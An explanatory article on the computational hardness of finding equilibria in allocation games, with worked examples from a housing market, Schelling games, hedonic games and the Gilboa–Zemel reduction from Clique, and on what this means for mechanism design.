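# Computational hardness of equilibria in allocation games and its consequences for mechanism design

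## What is an allocation game, and what does it mean to compute an equilibrium?

In an allocation game, several self-interested agents compete for goods, places or partners, and their combined choices determine who gets what. Examples include firms bidding for radio licences and students applying to schools. Economists predict how such a game will end by looking for an equilibrium, an outcome that no agent has a reason to disturb. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also studied how much computation it takes to find one. For many allocation games, no known method is practical once the game grows beyond a modest size. This matters to designers of auctions, admission systems and other allocation rules because they usually rely on the agents, or on a computer, to reach the equilibrium.

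### Three buyers and three houses

A small housing market illustrates most of the ideas. Shapley and Shubik's *The Assignment Game I* gives figures for three owners with one house each and three buyers who want one house each. The owners will not sell for less than $18,000, $15,000 and $19,000. Subtracting an owner's minimum price from what the house is worth to a buyer gives the gain from that sale, here in thousands of dollars. The buyers' names are added for convenience.

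| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Cal | 2 | 6 | 0 |

(Cal's zero stands for no sale: house 3 is worth $17,000 to him, less than its owner will accept.)

Shapley and Shubik let the traders bargain freely. Suppose instead that every owner sells at the lowest acceptable price, each buyer chooses one house, and an owner chosen by several buyers draws lots among them. A buyer with one rival for the same house then expects half the gain in the table, and a buyer with two rivals expects a third. A buyer's strategy is the house they choose. A strategy profile is one choice for each buyer, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles.

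A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Take the profile in which Ann and Cal go to house 2 and Ben goes to house 1. Each buyer has two other houses to consider, so there are six deviations to check:

| | Expects now | If moving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (house 2, with Cal) | 3.5 | 2.5 at house 1, 2 at house 3 |
| Ben (house 1, alone) | 8 | 3 at house 2, 3 at house 3 |
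| Cal (house 2, with Ann) | 3 | 1 at house 1, 0 at house 3 |

Nobody gains by moving, so the profile is an equilibrium. Going through the other 26 profiles in the same way turns up two more. In one, Ann has house 1 to herself while Ben and Cal draw lots for house 2. In the other, Ann and Ben draw lots for house 2 and Cal takes house 1. (Cal would expect exactly the same from joining the crowd at house 2, and a tie is not a gain.)

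The three equilibria differ in social welfare, the sum of all agents' utilities. It is 14.5 in the equilibrium shown in the table, 12.5 in the one where Ann has house 1, and 10 in the one where Cal has house 1. All three leave house 3 empty. The best possible assignment sends Ann to house 3, Ben to house 1 and Cal to house 2, for a total of 16. It is not an equilibrium because Ann would give up her certain gain of 2 for a 50% chance of 7.

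### Other ways for an outcome to last

Agents may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over an agent's choices, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a profile of such distributions in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own. The house game has one in which Cal always goes to house 2, Ann picks house 1 with probability 10/11 and house 2 otherwise, and Ben picks house 1 with probability 8/11 and house 2 otherwise. Ann then expects 35/11, or about 3.2, from either of her two houses and 2 from house 3. Ben expects 48/11, or about 4.4, from either of his and 3 from house 3. Cal expects nearly 5 from house 2 and could get at most 2 elsewhere, so none of the three can gain by changing strategy. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium, but John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a mixed one.

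Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, defines an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium as a profile in which no agent can gain more than ε in expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. The assignment worth 16 meets this definition only if ε is at least 1.5, because Ann could raise her expected payoff from 2 to 3.5 by moving from house 3 to house 2, and nobody else can gain by moving. Whether 1.5 is small depends on the scale of the payoffs, so theorists usually rescale them first so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value. The largest payoff here is Ben's 9, so rescaling divides Ann's possible gain of 1.5 by 9, which makes it one sixth.

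These definitions all consider agents who act alone, but in a real market two people can make a deal. Suppose Ann loses the draw for house 2 to Cal. She can overturn the result by offering the owner $16,000 instead of $15,000, which leaves the owner $1,000 better off and Ann $6,000 better off. An allocation is stable if no agent or permitted group of agents can profit by leaving or upsetting it. If only single agents may leave, every set of sales in which nobody loses money is stable. If any group may trade among its own members, far fewer outcomes are stable, and economists call these the core. Shapley and Shubik showed that in their market the only groups that matter are pairs of one buyer and one owner. An outcome is in the core when the gains add up to 16 and each such pair together gets at least its figure in the table.

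A market equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation at which every agent gets its best affordable bundle and supply meets demand. At the owners' lowest prices, all three buyers want house 2, so demand for it exceeds supply. At prices of $22,000, $20,500 and $19,000 for houses 1, 2 and 3, each buyer wants a different house. Ann would gain $1,000 at house 1, $1,500 at house 2 and $2,000 at house 3, so she takes house 3. Ben does best at house 1, where he gains $4,000. Cal gains only at house 2, by $500. The buyers' own choices at these prices produce the assignment worth 16, which the game of drawing lots could not sustain. The lowest equilibrium prices are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000.

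Shapley and Shubik proved that the core and the market equilibria coincide exactly in this market, but in other markets they can easily differ. *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Roth and Postlewaite, 1977) gives an example with three traders who each own one house and can only swap, without money. Trader 1 most wants trader 3's house, and next trader 2's. Trader 2 most wants trader 1's. Trader 3 most wants trader 2's, and otherwise prefers to stay put. If traders 1 and 2 swap, the outcome is in the core. Traders 1 and 3 would both prefer a three-way exchange that gives everyone their first choice, but they need trader 2 to carry it out, and she gains nothing by helping because she already has the house she wants. Yet no prices support the swap as a market equilibrium. The swap also would not last, because afterward traders 1 and 3 each hold the house the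 other wants and can trade without trader 2. A claim that stable allocations are hard to find is therefore of little use without knowing which groups may deviate and which goods they can trade when they do.

### Why a designer cares which outcome the agents reach

Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, describes mechanism design as designing a game in which agents "motivated only by self-interest" achieve the designer's goals. The mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' reports or bids into an allocation and any payments. In the housing market, drawing lots at the owners' lowest prices is one mechanism and posting the three prices above is another. A designer who wants the largest total gain should prefer the posted prices.

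A designer who has to allocate the houses by lot must also worry about which equilibrium the buyers reach. Suppose all three buyers start at house 2, their favourite. If Ann reconsiders first, she moves to house 1, and the game stops at the equilibrium worth 12.5. If Ben reconsiders first, he moves to house 1, and the game stops at the equilibrium worth 14.5. The rules and the buyers' tastes are the same in both cases, so the $2,000 difference depends only on who reconsiders first. A guarantee that some equilibrium is good is therefore of little use to the designer if the agents may settle in a different one.

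Posting the right prices avoids this, but someone has to compute them. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, argue that for societies at large, it doesn't matter in practice that an allocation is the best if computing it would take exponential time. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, says that a mechanism should be easy to play as well as to run, so that participants don't have to perform difficult computations. He also holds that an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if the agents can compute it with reasonable effort.

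"Computing an equilibrium" can mean deciding whether an equilibrium exists, finding any equilibrium, or, more demandingly, finding a good one, such as one that maximizes social welfare or gives every player at least a given payoff. The difficulty of these tasks can differ sharply within the same game.

The house game is guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) cites Robert Rosenthal's theorem that every congestion game has one. In a congestion game, agents choose resources, and the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Igal Milchtaich extended the guarantee to games in which each agent picks a single resource and has its own view of what each is worth, which covers Ann, Ben and Cal. The guarantee can fail when agents also differ in weight, as a lorry fills more of a road than a car does. *Congestion Games with Complementarities*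 (2017) reports that Milchtaich built an example of such a game with only three players and no pure equilibrium. Market equilibria are not guaranteed either, since Roughgarden notes that with indivisible goods, prices that balance supply and demand may not exist.

### Why checking everything fails

For three buyers, 27 profiles with six deviations each make 162 comparisons, which a person could do by hand in an evening. But the number grows quickly. Twenty goods can go to ten agents in 10^20 ways, since each good has ten possible owners. A computer that examined a billion allocations every second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Faster computers hardly help, because one ten times as fast could handle only 21 goods in the same time.

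A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. Roughgarden compares two tasks. In the first, 1,000 new doctors and 1,000 hospitals have ranked each other, and the goal is a stable matching, one in which no doctor and hospital prefer each other to their assigned partners. There are more possible matchings than the estimated number of atoms in the known universe, but the deferred acceptance algorithm of David Gale and Lloyd Shapley finds a stable one in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of doctors. It exploits the structure of the problem and examines only a tiny fraction of the matchings. In the second task, a company with 150 employees, many of whom do not get along, needs a committee of fifteen with no two members at odds. There are a little over 10^20 possible committees, far fewer than the number of matchings, but nobody knows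 a general method that is much faster than checking them one by one.

Computer scientists classify an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that, for some constants c and k, it never takes more than c·n^k steps on an input of length n. Deferred acceptance runs in polynomial time, but exhaustive search, which may have to check all n! matchings between two groups of n, does not. The gap between polynomial and factorial growth is large even for small n. At n = 10, 100n² is 10,000 and n! is about 3.6 million. At n = 25, 100n² is 62,500 and n! is above 10^25. An algorithm that needs n^100 steps is polynomial but useless in practice. Roughgarden argues that, empirically, problems with any polynomial-time algorithm have almost always turned out to have a fast one.

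For some games, all of these tasks are easy. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) studies congestion games in which every agent picks one resource from the same list, and some agents are selfish while others are pure altruists. Such a game may lack a pure equilibrium, but a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether one exists and, if so, computes the best and the worst.

### Clique, reductions and NP-hardness

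The committee problem is better known as Clique. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge, and the problem is to decide whether a given graph contains a clique of k vertices. For example, suppose a graph has vertices 1 to 5 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a clique of size three. There is no clique of size four, because it would need six edges and the graph has only five.

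Finding a clique may take a long time, but a computer can check a proposed one quickly by looking up every pair of its vertices. The class NP consists of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a pure equilibrium of the house game is also in NP. With 100 buyers and 100 houses there are 10^200 profiles, but checking whether any one of them is an equilibrium takes only 9,900 comparisons, 99 for each buyer.

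Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using a reduction, which is a fast translation of one problem into the other. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns every instance of A into an instance of B that has a solution exactly when the original has one, and it turns any solution of the new instance back into a solution of the original. B is then at least as hard as A, because any fast algorithm for B, combined with the reduction, gives a fast algorithm for A.

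The five-vertex graph gives an easy example. The Independent Set problem is to find k vertices with no edges between them. If we remove every edge of the graph and connect every pair of vertices that had no edge, we get the edges 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 and 3–5. Vertices 1, 2 and 3, which formed a clique, now have no edges between them. The same exchange works on any graph, so an algorithm for Independent Set also solves Clique. To prove an allocation problem hard, one has to translate Clique into the allocation problem, because the reverse translation would show only that Clique is at least as hard.

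A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Richard Karp then reduced satisfiability to Clique and other problems. Because reductions can be chained, a single reduction from Clique is enough to prove a new problem NP-hard.

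Such translations exist for questions about equilibria. Juliane Dunkel and Andreas Schulz, cited in *Congestion Games with Complementarities*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a congestion game on a network has a pure equilibrium when the players have different weights. *Congestion Games with Mixed Objectives* (2016) proves the same for another family of congestion games by a reduction from Independent Set. For games with two players, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least a given payoff. Because a mixed equilibrium always exists, the difficulty of finding one is measured with a different complexity class, called PPAD.

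None of this proves that fast algorithms are impossible. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is still open. If they are equal, every problem in NP, including Clique, has a polynomial-time algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Most of the field also assumes they differ, and an NP-hardness result for an allocation game rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only under that assumption.

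Stronger assumptions are riskier, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. It was the claim that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is false. Theorems that derive a specific running time from the hypothesis no longer support their conclusions, though Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those conclusions may still be true. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP.

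## How does a reduction from Clique prove a stable allocation hard to find?

Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a model of segregation in which agents of two types live on a line or a grid and move when too few of their neighbours are of their own type. He found that almost complete segregation could follow even if every agent would accept a mixed neighbourhood. *Schelling Games on Graphs* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) turns the model into an allocation game and proves, by a reduction from Clique, that deciding whether the game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete.

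### The game

The places are the vertices of a graph. Each holds at most one agent, and some are empty. Every agent has a type, here red or blue, and two agents of the same type are friends. Stubborn agents have a fixed place and never leave it. Strategic agents may jump to any empty place, and all they care about is the share of friends among their neighbours. An agent with f friends and e other agents next to it has utility

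u = f / (f + e),

or 0 if it has no friends nearby. Empty neighbouring places don't count. In an equilibrium, no strategic agent gains by jumping.

Some of these games have no equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues give an example with ten strategic agents, five of each type, on a tree with eleven places. Wherever the agents stand, one of them gains by moving to the empty place.

### Turning a graph into a game

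Suppose we want to know whether a graph H contains a clique of s vertices. The reduction builds a game with s strategic agents, all red. The other agents are stubborn and serve only to set how attractive each empty place is. The proof assumes that s is at least 5, so we use s = 5 here. The places form three separate components.

G1 is a copy of H with every vertex empty, plus s − 2 = 3 extra places. Each extra place holds a stubborn blue agent and has an edge to every vertex of the copy. An agent who settles in the copy therefore always has three blue neighbours.

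G2 has s − 2 = 3 empty places, all adjacent to the same 4s = 20 stubborn agents, of whom 2s + 1 = 11 are red and 9 are blue. No two empty places are adjacent, so each is worth 11/20 whatever the other strategic agents do.

G3 has three empty places, x, y and z, and 121 stubborn agents, 41 red and 80 blue. An edge connects x and y, so an agent at x and an agent at y are friends.

| Empty place | Stubborn neighbours | Utility of a strategic agent there |
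|---|---|---|
| Vertex of the copy of H | 3 blue | at most 4/7 (0.571) |
| Any of the three in G2 | 11 red, 9 blue | 11/20 (0.55) |
| x | 1 red, 2 blue | 1/3 (0.333), or 1/2 if y is occupied |
| y | 41 red, 80 blue | 41/121 (0.339), or 42/122 (0.344) if x is occupied |
| z | 5 red, 7 blue | 5/12 (0.417) |

The game has only 6s + 120 places besides the vertices of H, so a computer can construct it quickly, as a reduction requires.

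### With a clique, and without one

Suppose H has a clique of five vertices, and put the five strategic agents on it. Each has the other four as friends and three blue neighbours, so its utility is (s − 1)/((s − 1) + (s − 2)) = 4/7. At another vertex of the copy it would still have three blue neighbours and at most four friends, so it can't do better there. Moving to G2 would give it 11/20, and moving to G3 would give it at most 5/12 while x and y are both empty. No agent gains by moving, so the assignment is an equilibrium. For larger s the margin over G2 shrinks but stays positive, because the clique gives 1/2 + 1/(4s − 6) and G2 gives 1/2 + 1/(4s).

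Now suppose H has no clique of five vertices but an equilibrium exists. Then no strategic agent can be in the copy of H. To see why, suppose some are. If every agent there had four strategic neighbours, the five would form a clique, so at least one has at most three friends. It also has three blue neighbours, so its utility is at most 1/2. It would rather be in G2, so all three places in G2 must be full. That leaves at most two agents in the copy, each with at most one friend and three blue neighbours, for a utility of at most 1/4. Every empty place in G3 offers at least 1/3, so these agents would move there, which contradicts the equilibrium.

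All five agents are then in G2 and G3. No place in G3 is ever worth more than 1/2, so the agents fill the three places in G2, and two agents are left for x, y and z. There are three cases:

- If they are at x and y, the agent at y has 42/122 and moves to z for 5/12.
- If they are at x and z, the agent at x has 1/3 and moves to y for 41/121.
- If they are at y and z, the agent at z has 5/12 and moves to x for 1/2.

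Each move produces the next case on the list, and the last move leads back to the first. The two agents can keep moving forever, and there is no equilibrium.

The argument also shows that the five agents occupy a clique in any equilibrium, so anyone who finds an equilibrium has also found a clique. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes one comparison for each pair of a strategic agent and an empty place, so the problem is in NP, and the reduction makes it NP-complete.

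The reduction needs the assumption about s because, for s = 3, agents on a triangle would have utility 2/3 and stay there, but an equilibrium can also exist when H has no triangle. If H has an edge and no triangle, two agents can take the ends of the edge, where each has one friend and one blue neighbour, and the third can take the only free place in G2. The pair have utility 1/2 each, and the best place open to them in G3 is worth 5/12, so this is an equilibrium. Excluding small values of s does not weaken the hardness result, since a computer can find any clique of up to four vertices in polynomial time by checking every group of that size.

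### Maximising welfare, and agents who swap

A planner who could tell the agents where to live would also face a hard problem. Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any assignment reaches a given social welfare, counting only the strategic agents. The reduction is again from Clique, but it needs neither G2 nor G3, because the assignment doesn't have to be stable. It keeps the copy of H and one stubborn blue agent adjacent to every vertex of the copy. A strategic agent with r red neighbours has utility r/(r + 1), which is at most (s − 1)/s. The total reaches s − 1 only if every strategic agent is next to all the others.

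The five-vertex graph from the previous section has edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. When s = 3, agents on the clique 1, 2, 3 have 2/3 each, for a total of 2. If they are on 2, 3 and 4 instead, the agent on 3 has 2/3 and the other two have 1/2 each, for a total of 5/3.

When every place is occupied, agents can move only by swapping. Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, study this version, in which two agents swap places if both strictly gain, and prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also NP-complete. Their construction has strategic agents of both colours. If H has a large enough clique, the red ones can settle on it. If it doesn't, five red and five blue agents end up on a ten-vertex tree whose root has three children with two leaves each, and there is no equilibrium because some pair on the tree always wants to swap.

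*Equilibria in Schelling Games* (Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem stays NP-hard for both jumps and swaps when every agent is strategic. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the many stubborn agents, who refuse to move, in both equilibrium proofs. The new proof for swaps replaces each stubborn agent with an ordinary one. It attaches many new places to that agent's vertex and fills them with its friends, so that its utility is already higher than any swap could give it. The harder part was to make sure that agents of the right type occupy these places in every equilibrium, which the proof does by treating the two types unequally in the construction.

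The agents' tastes matter more. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025), which studies agents who want many different types around them, reports an earlier result that swap games with such agents have a potential function on every graph. This function changes in the same direction with every profitable swap, so the swapping must end at an equilibrium. If the same agents jump to empty places instead, their moves may repeat in a cycle.

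### The general recipe

Nguyen (2010), in *NP-hardness of pure Nash equilibrium in Scheduling and Connection Games*, describes the method as a general framework. The first step is to find a small game with no equilibrium, which Nguyen calls a negated gadget. (A gadget is a small part of a constructed instance that forces one particular behaviour.) The reduction then embeds this gadget in a larger game that encodes a hard problem, so that only a solution to the problem stops the gadget from preventing an equilibrium.

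In the Schelling proof, choosing places in the copy of H means choosing vertices of H. Because of the three blue neighbours, an agent there gets more than the 11/20 available in G2 only if all the other strategic agents are next to it. G3 has no equilibrium of its own when exactly two agents are in it. G2 connects G3 to the copy of H because it has room for all but two of the agents.

In that reduction, the clique keeps the gadget stable by drawing the agents away from it. Nguyen's scheduling game instead keeps its gadget stable by adding load to one of the machines. Players choose machines for their jobs, and each tries to minimize the total load on the machines it uses. The gadget has three players and four machines, which are enough for a game without an equilibrium. The reduction is from Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two sets with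 the same sum. For each number, a player with a job of that size chooses between two machines. If the two loads are equal, another player has no incentive to remove a load of 3 from one of the gadget's machines. One of the gadget's players then has a total load of 15 and would have 16 after moving, so it stays. Without the extra load, it would have only 13 after moving, and the cycle would start again. If the two loads are unequal, a player leaves the fuller machine, and its arrival elsewhere causes the extra load to be moved out of the gadget.

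A game is not computationally hard just because its agents can keep changing partners forever. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives an example by Akihisa Tamura with four men and four women, who can form 24 different matchings. Suppose we repeatedly match a man and a woman who prefer each other to their current partners, and match their former partners with each other. This process never ends from 16 of the 24 starting points. Yet five of the matchings are stable, and deferred acceptance finds one quickly.

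### Why Clique, and when to start from something else

Clique suits allocation problems because each agent can check its own part of the solution. If each of s agents has the other s − 1 as neighbours, the agents occupy a clique, so a utility that depends only on an agent's neighbours can enforce a condition on the whole group. The agents can also be identical, since it doesn't matter which agent occupies which vertex of the clique. Similar reductions work for two-player games and for matching markets with couples.

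For some games, problems other than Clique are better starting points. In a hedonic game, agents split into groups, and each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. A partition into groups is core stable if no set of agents would all rather form a group of their own. Because every agent must be placed in a group, finding such a partition resembles a covering problem more than a search for one good group. Coralio Ballester used a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets to prove that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete when each agent lists the groups it prefers to being alone. In Exact Cover by 3-Sets, one must choose from a list of triples so that every element of a given set is in exactly one chosen triple.

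Woeginger's version of the proof has three players for each element, x, x′ and x″. Player x most prefers the listed triples that contain x, then x″, then x′, then being alone. Player x′ prefers x to x″, player x″ prefers x′ to x, and both prefer either partner to being alone. Suppose x is not in one of its triples. Then any pair among the three breaks up, because the player left alone will accept either partner. If x and x′ pair up, x leaves for x″; if x and x″ pair up, x″ leaves for x′; and if x′ and x″ pair up, x′ leaves for x. The three players can settle only if x joins a triple, because then x′ and x″ can form a pair and x won't want to return. A core-stable partition therefore puts every element into a listed triple, so these triples form an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover gives a core-stable partition.

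A reduction from Satisfiability can show that a problem remains hard when each agent cares about very few others. *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* (Peters and Elkind, 2015) proves that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-hard if agents can rank their possible partners freely and sufficiently dislike groups that contain enemies. This holds even if no agent has more than three friends. A reduction from Clique that simply turned edges into friendships could not prove this, because in a graph where no vertex has more than three neighbours, no clique has more than four vertices and the largest is easy to find. Satisfiability stays NP-complete when each clause has three literals and each variable appears only four times, so a reduction from it can produce games in which every agent has few friends.

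The gadget is a ring with an odd number of agents. Each agent's only friends are its two neighbours, and it prefers the clockwise one. In a ring of five, at most two pairs can form, so at least one agent is left over. The agent whose clockwise neighbour is left over prefers that neighbour to its current partner, so it leaves its partner. The proof uses one ring of nine agents for each clause and links three agents in each ring to outside agents that represent the clause's literals. If one of those outside agents pairs with an agent from the ring, the other eight can form stable pairs.

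### When even checking is hard

Checking a Schelling equilibrium is easy because agents move one at a time. With 100 strategic agents and 20 empty places, there are 2,000 possible jumps to check. A core-stable outcome must also withstand deviations by groups, and 100 agents can form more than 10^30 groups. Sometimes a game's structure lets a computer avoid checking every group, but for many hedonic games nobody knows of any such structure.

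Shao-Chin Sung and Dinko Dimitrov proved that checking whether a partition is core stable can be hard, and Woeginger gives a short proof by a reduction from Clique. Each agent regards every other as a friend or an enemy. It wants as few enemies as possible in its group and, after that, as many friends as possible. The reduction takes a graph and a number k, and turns the vertices into agents and the edges into friendships. Each of these agents also gets k − 2 new companions, with whom it forms a group of k − 1 mutual friends. The partition into these groups is core stable unless the original graph has a clique of k vertices, whose members would all leave to be together.

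On the five-vertex graph with k = 3, each of the five agents is paired with one companion. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each have one friend in their pair and would have two if they formed a group, so the partition is unstable. With k = 4, there are five groups of three, and nobody leaves because no four agents are mutual friends.

Naming a group that wants to leave is a short proof that a partition is unstable, and it is quick to check. Checking stability is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. No short proof that a partition is stable is known in general. Rothe and Schlotter (2025) proved in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* that checking core stability is coNP-complete in four kinds of game in which agents also care how their friends feel about a group.

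Deciding whether a stable partition exists can be easy even when checking whether a given partition is stable is hard. In Sung and Dimitrov's games, a core-stable partition always exists, because repeatedly setting aside a largest group of mutual friends among the remaining agents produces one. But finding a core-stable partition is NP-hard, because every such partition contains a largest clique of the friendship graph. If it didn't, the members of a largest clique would leave their groups to form one together.

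In other games, deciding whether a stable partition exists is harder than any problem in NP, at least on the usual assumptions. The question is whether there is a partition such that, for every group, the group does not want to leave. Problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a quickly checkable condition holds?" form the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in additive hedonic games, where each agent assigns a number to every other agent and values a group at the sum of the numbers it assigns to the group's other members. Peters (2015), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, showed that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if any two agents value each other equally and each assigns a nonzero value to at most ten others. In his reduction,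 the partition encodes truth values for one set of variables, and a group that wants to leave encodes truth values for another set.

The difference matters in practice. Peters points out that general-purpose solvers for satisfiability and integer programming have become very good, so he expects NP-complete stability problems to be manageable in many realistic cases. For the core, he thinks a program would probably have to call such a solver exponentially many times. He attributes the extra difficulty to the size of the groups that may leave. If only groups up to some fixed size can leave, a computer can check all of them in polynomial time, so the existence problem is in NP.

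The same division appears in much of the field. In *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, Matan Gilboa (2026) observes that deciding whether a stable partition exists is often NP-complete when single agents deviate, but Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the core and related group notions in the main classes of hedonic game. Gilboa studies strongly popular partitions, which beat every other partition in a majority vote among the agents. There can be at most one, since two such partitions would each have to beat the other. Gilboa proved that deciding whether one exists is complete for a recently defined class that contains NP and coNP and lies inside Σ₂ᵖ. The problem can be solved in polynomial time in additive games where no agent assigns a negative value to another. The group of all agents is then the only candidate, and it is strongly popular exactly when the positive values connect everyone.

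### What the proofs leave open about ordinary instances

An NP-hardness proof concerns algorithms that must be correct on every instance, and the instances it constructs can be very different from those that arise in practice. In G3, an agent at x moves to y because this raises its utility from 1/3 to 41/121, a gain of about 0.0055. If agents ignored gains below 0.01, two of them could stay at x and z with the others in G2, and the game would have a stable outcome whether or not H had a clique. So this reduction does not show that approximate equilibria are hard to find.

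Restricting the graph can also remove the difficulty. Elkind and colleagues show that jump games always have an equilibrium on stars, paths and rings, and that finding one takes polynomial time. On trees there may be none, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether one exists when the number of types is fixed. For the swap version, Kreisel and colleagues list graphs that always have an equilibrium, including paths, grids and all graphs whose vertices have the same number of neighbours. Schelling's own examples were lines and grids. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) finds that swap equilibria are also easy to compute in hedonic games whose agents are points on a line. Some of its jump games can cycle but still always have an equilibrium.

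A hardness result may also depend on what agents are allowed to do. In *Flow Allocation Games*, Bertschinger, Hoefer and Schmand study firms that owe each other money and choose whom to pay first. If each firm must rank its debts and pay them in that order, there may be no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard. If the same firms, with the same debts, may instead rank the individual units of each debt, there is always an outcome that no group of firms can improve on for all its members, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

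Random instances can behave differently from the worst case. In additive hedonic games, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a Nash-stable partition, in which no agent would rather join another group or be alone. But *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025) reports that large random hedonic games almost never have one, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about nearly all of these games. If an agent also needs the consent of the group it joins, stable partitions exist in random games and can be computed quickly.

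## Why is the best equilibrium harder to find than any equilibrium?

A Schelling game may have no equilibrium, and the reductions in the previous section exploit that. If mixed strategies are allowed, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but it is still NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has one that gives each player at least a given payoff r. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) proves this by a reduction from Clique. In the games it constructs, a poor equilibrium is easy to find, but finding a good one requires finding a clique.

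### A game that rewards cliques

Suppose we want to know whether a graph with n vertices has a clique of k vertices. We could have two players each name a vertex, and give each of them a payoff of 1 if the vertices are adjacent and 0 otherwise. This game is too simple to answer the question, because the players can settle on the two ends of any edge and get 1 each, whether or not the graph has a larger clique.

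Gilboa and Zemel add two features. A player may set what we can call a trap on a vertex instead of naming one. If the other player names that vertex, the trapper gets k and the other player loses M = nk². Each player also gets a small bonus, ε = 1/(nk), when both name the same vertex.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Names a vertex | Names the same vertex | 1 + ε each |
| Names a vertex | Names an adjacent vertex | 1 each |
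| Names a vertex | Names any other vertex | 0 each |
| Sets a trap | Names the trapped vertex | k for player 1, −M for player 2 |
| Sets a trap | Names another vertex or sets a trap | 0 each |

The graph has a clique of k vertices exactly when the game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least r = 1 + ε/k.

For the five-vertex graph from the first section, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, setting k = 3 gives ε = 1/15, M = 45 and r = 1 + 1/45. If both players choose among vertices 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, they name the same vertex a third of the time and adjacent vertices otherwise, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + 1/45. Switching to vertex 4 would give a player an expected payoff of 1/3, and switching to vertex 5 would give 0. A trap on 1, 2 or 3 would catch the other player a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 1. Neither player gains by deviating,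 so this is an equilibrium.

In the poor equilibrium, both players always set traps. Each gets 0, and a player who named a vertex instead would get 0 or lose 45.

### What forces both players onto the same vertices

Suppose some equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of at least r. In any equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses with positive probability have the same expected payoff, so each of these strategies must have an expected payoff of at least r.

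The players therefore hardly ever set traps. A trap on a vertex that the other player never names gains nothing, so nobody uses it. If the other player names the vertex, the risk of losing 45 must be small enough to leave an expected payoff of at least r. In the example, this keeps the probability of each trap below 1/675.

The threat of traps still stops a player from relying on one or two vertices. If one player names a vertex with probability q, the other expects 3q from a trap there. No player expects more than 16/15 in this equilibrium, so q is at most 16/45, or about 0.36, and each player must use at least three vertices.

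A player who names vertex i gets the bonus, and so a payoff above 1, only if the other player names i too. The expected payoff from naming i is therefore at most 1 + εq, where q is now the probability that the other player names i. For this to reach 1 + ε/3, q must be at least 1/3. So each player gives a probability of at least 1/3 to every vertex that the other one uses. Since both use at least three vertices, they must use the same three, with probability 1/3 each. Their payoffs reach r only if those three vertices are all adjacent to one another.

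A graph with three vertices on the left and three on the right, where every left vertex is joined to every right one, shows why the bonus is necessary. The graph has no triangle. If one player picks a left vertex at random and the other picks a right vertex at random, their vertices are always adjacent and each player gets 1. A trap is also worth 1, so nobody deviates. Without the bonus, the target would be 1, and this equilibrium would meet it. With the bonus, ε is 1/18 and the target is 1 + 1/54, which the players miss because they never name the same vertex. If both players use the two ends of a single edge, a trap is worth 3/2, so they would deviate. If both use the same three vertices, at least two of those are on the same side and so are not adjacent.

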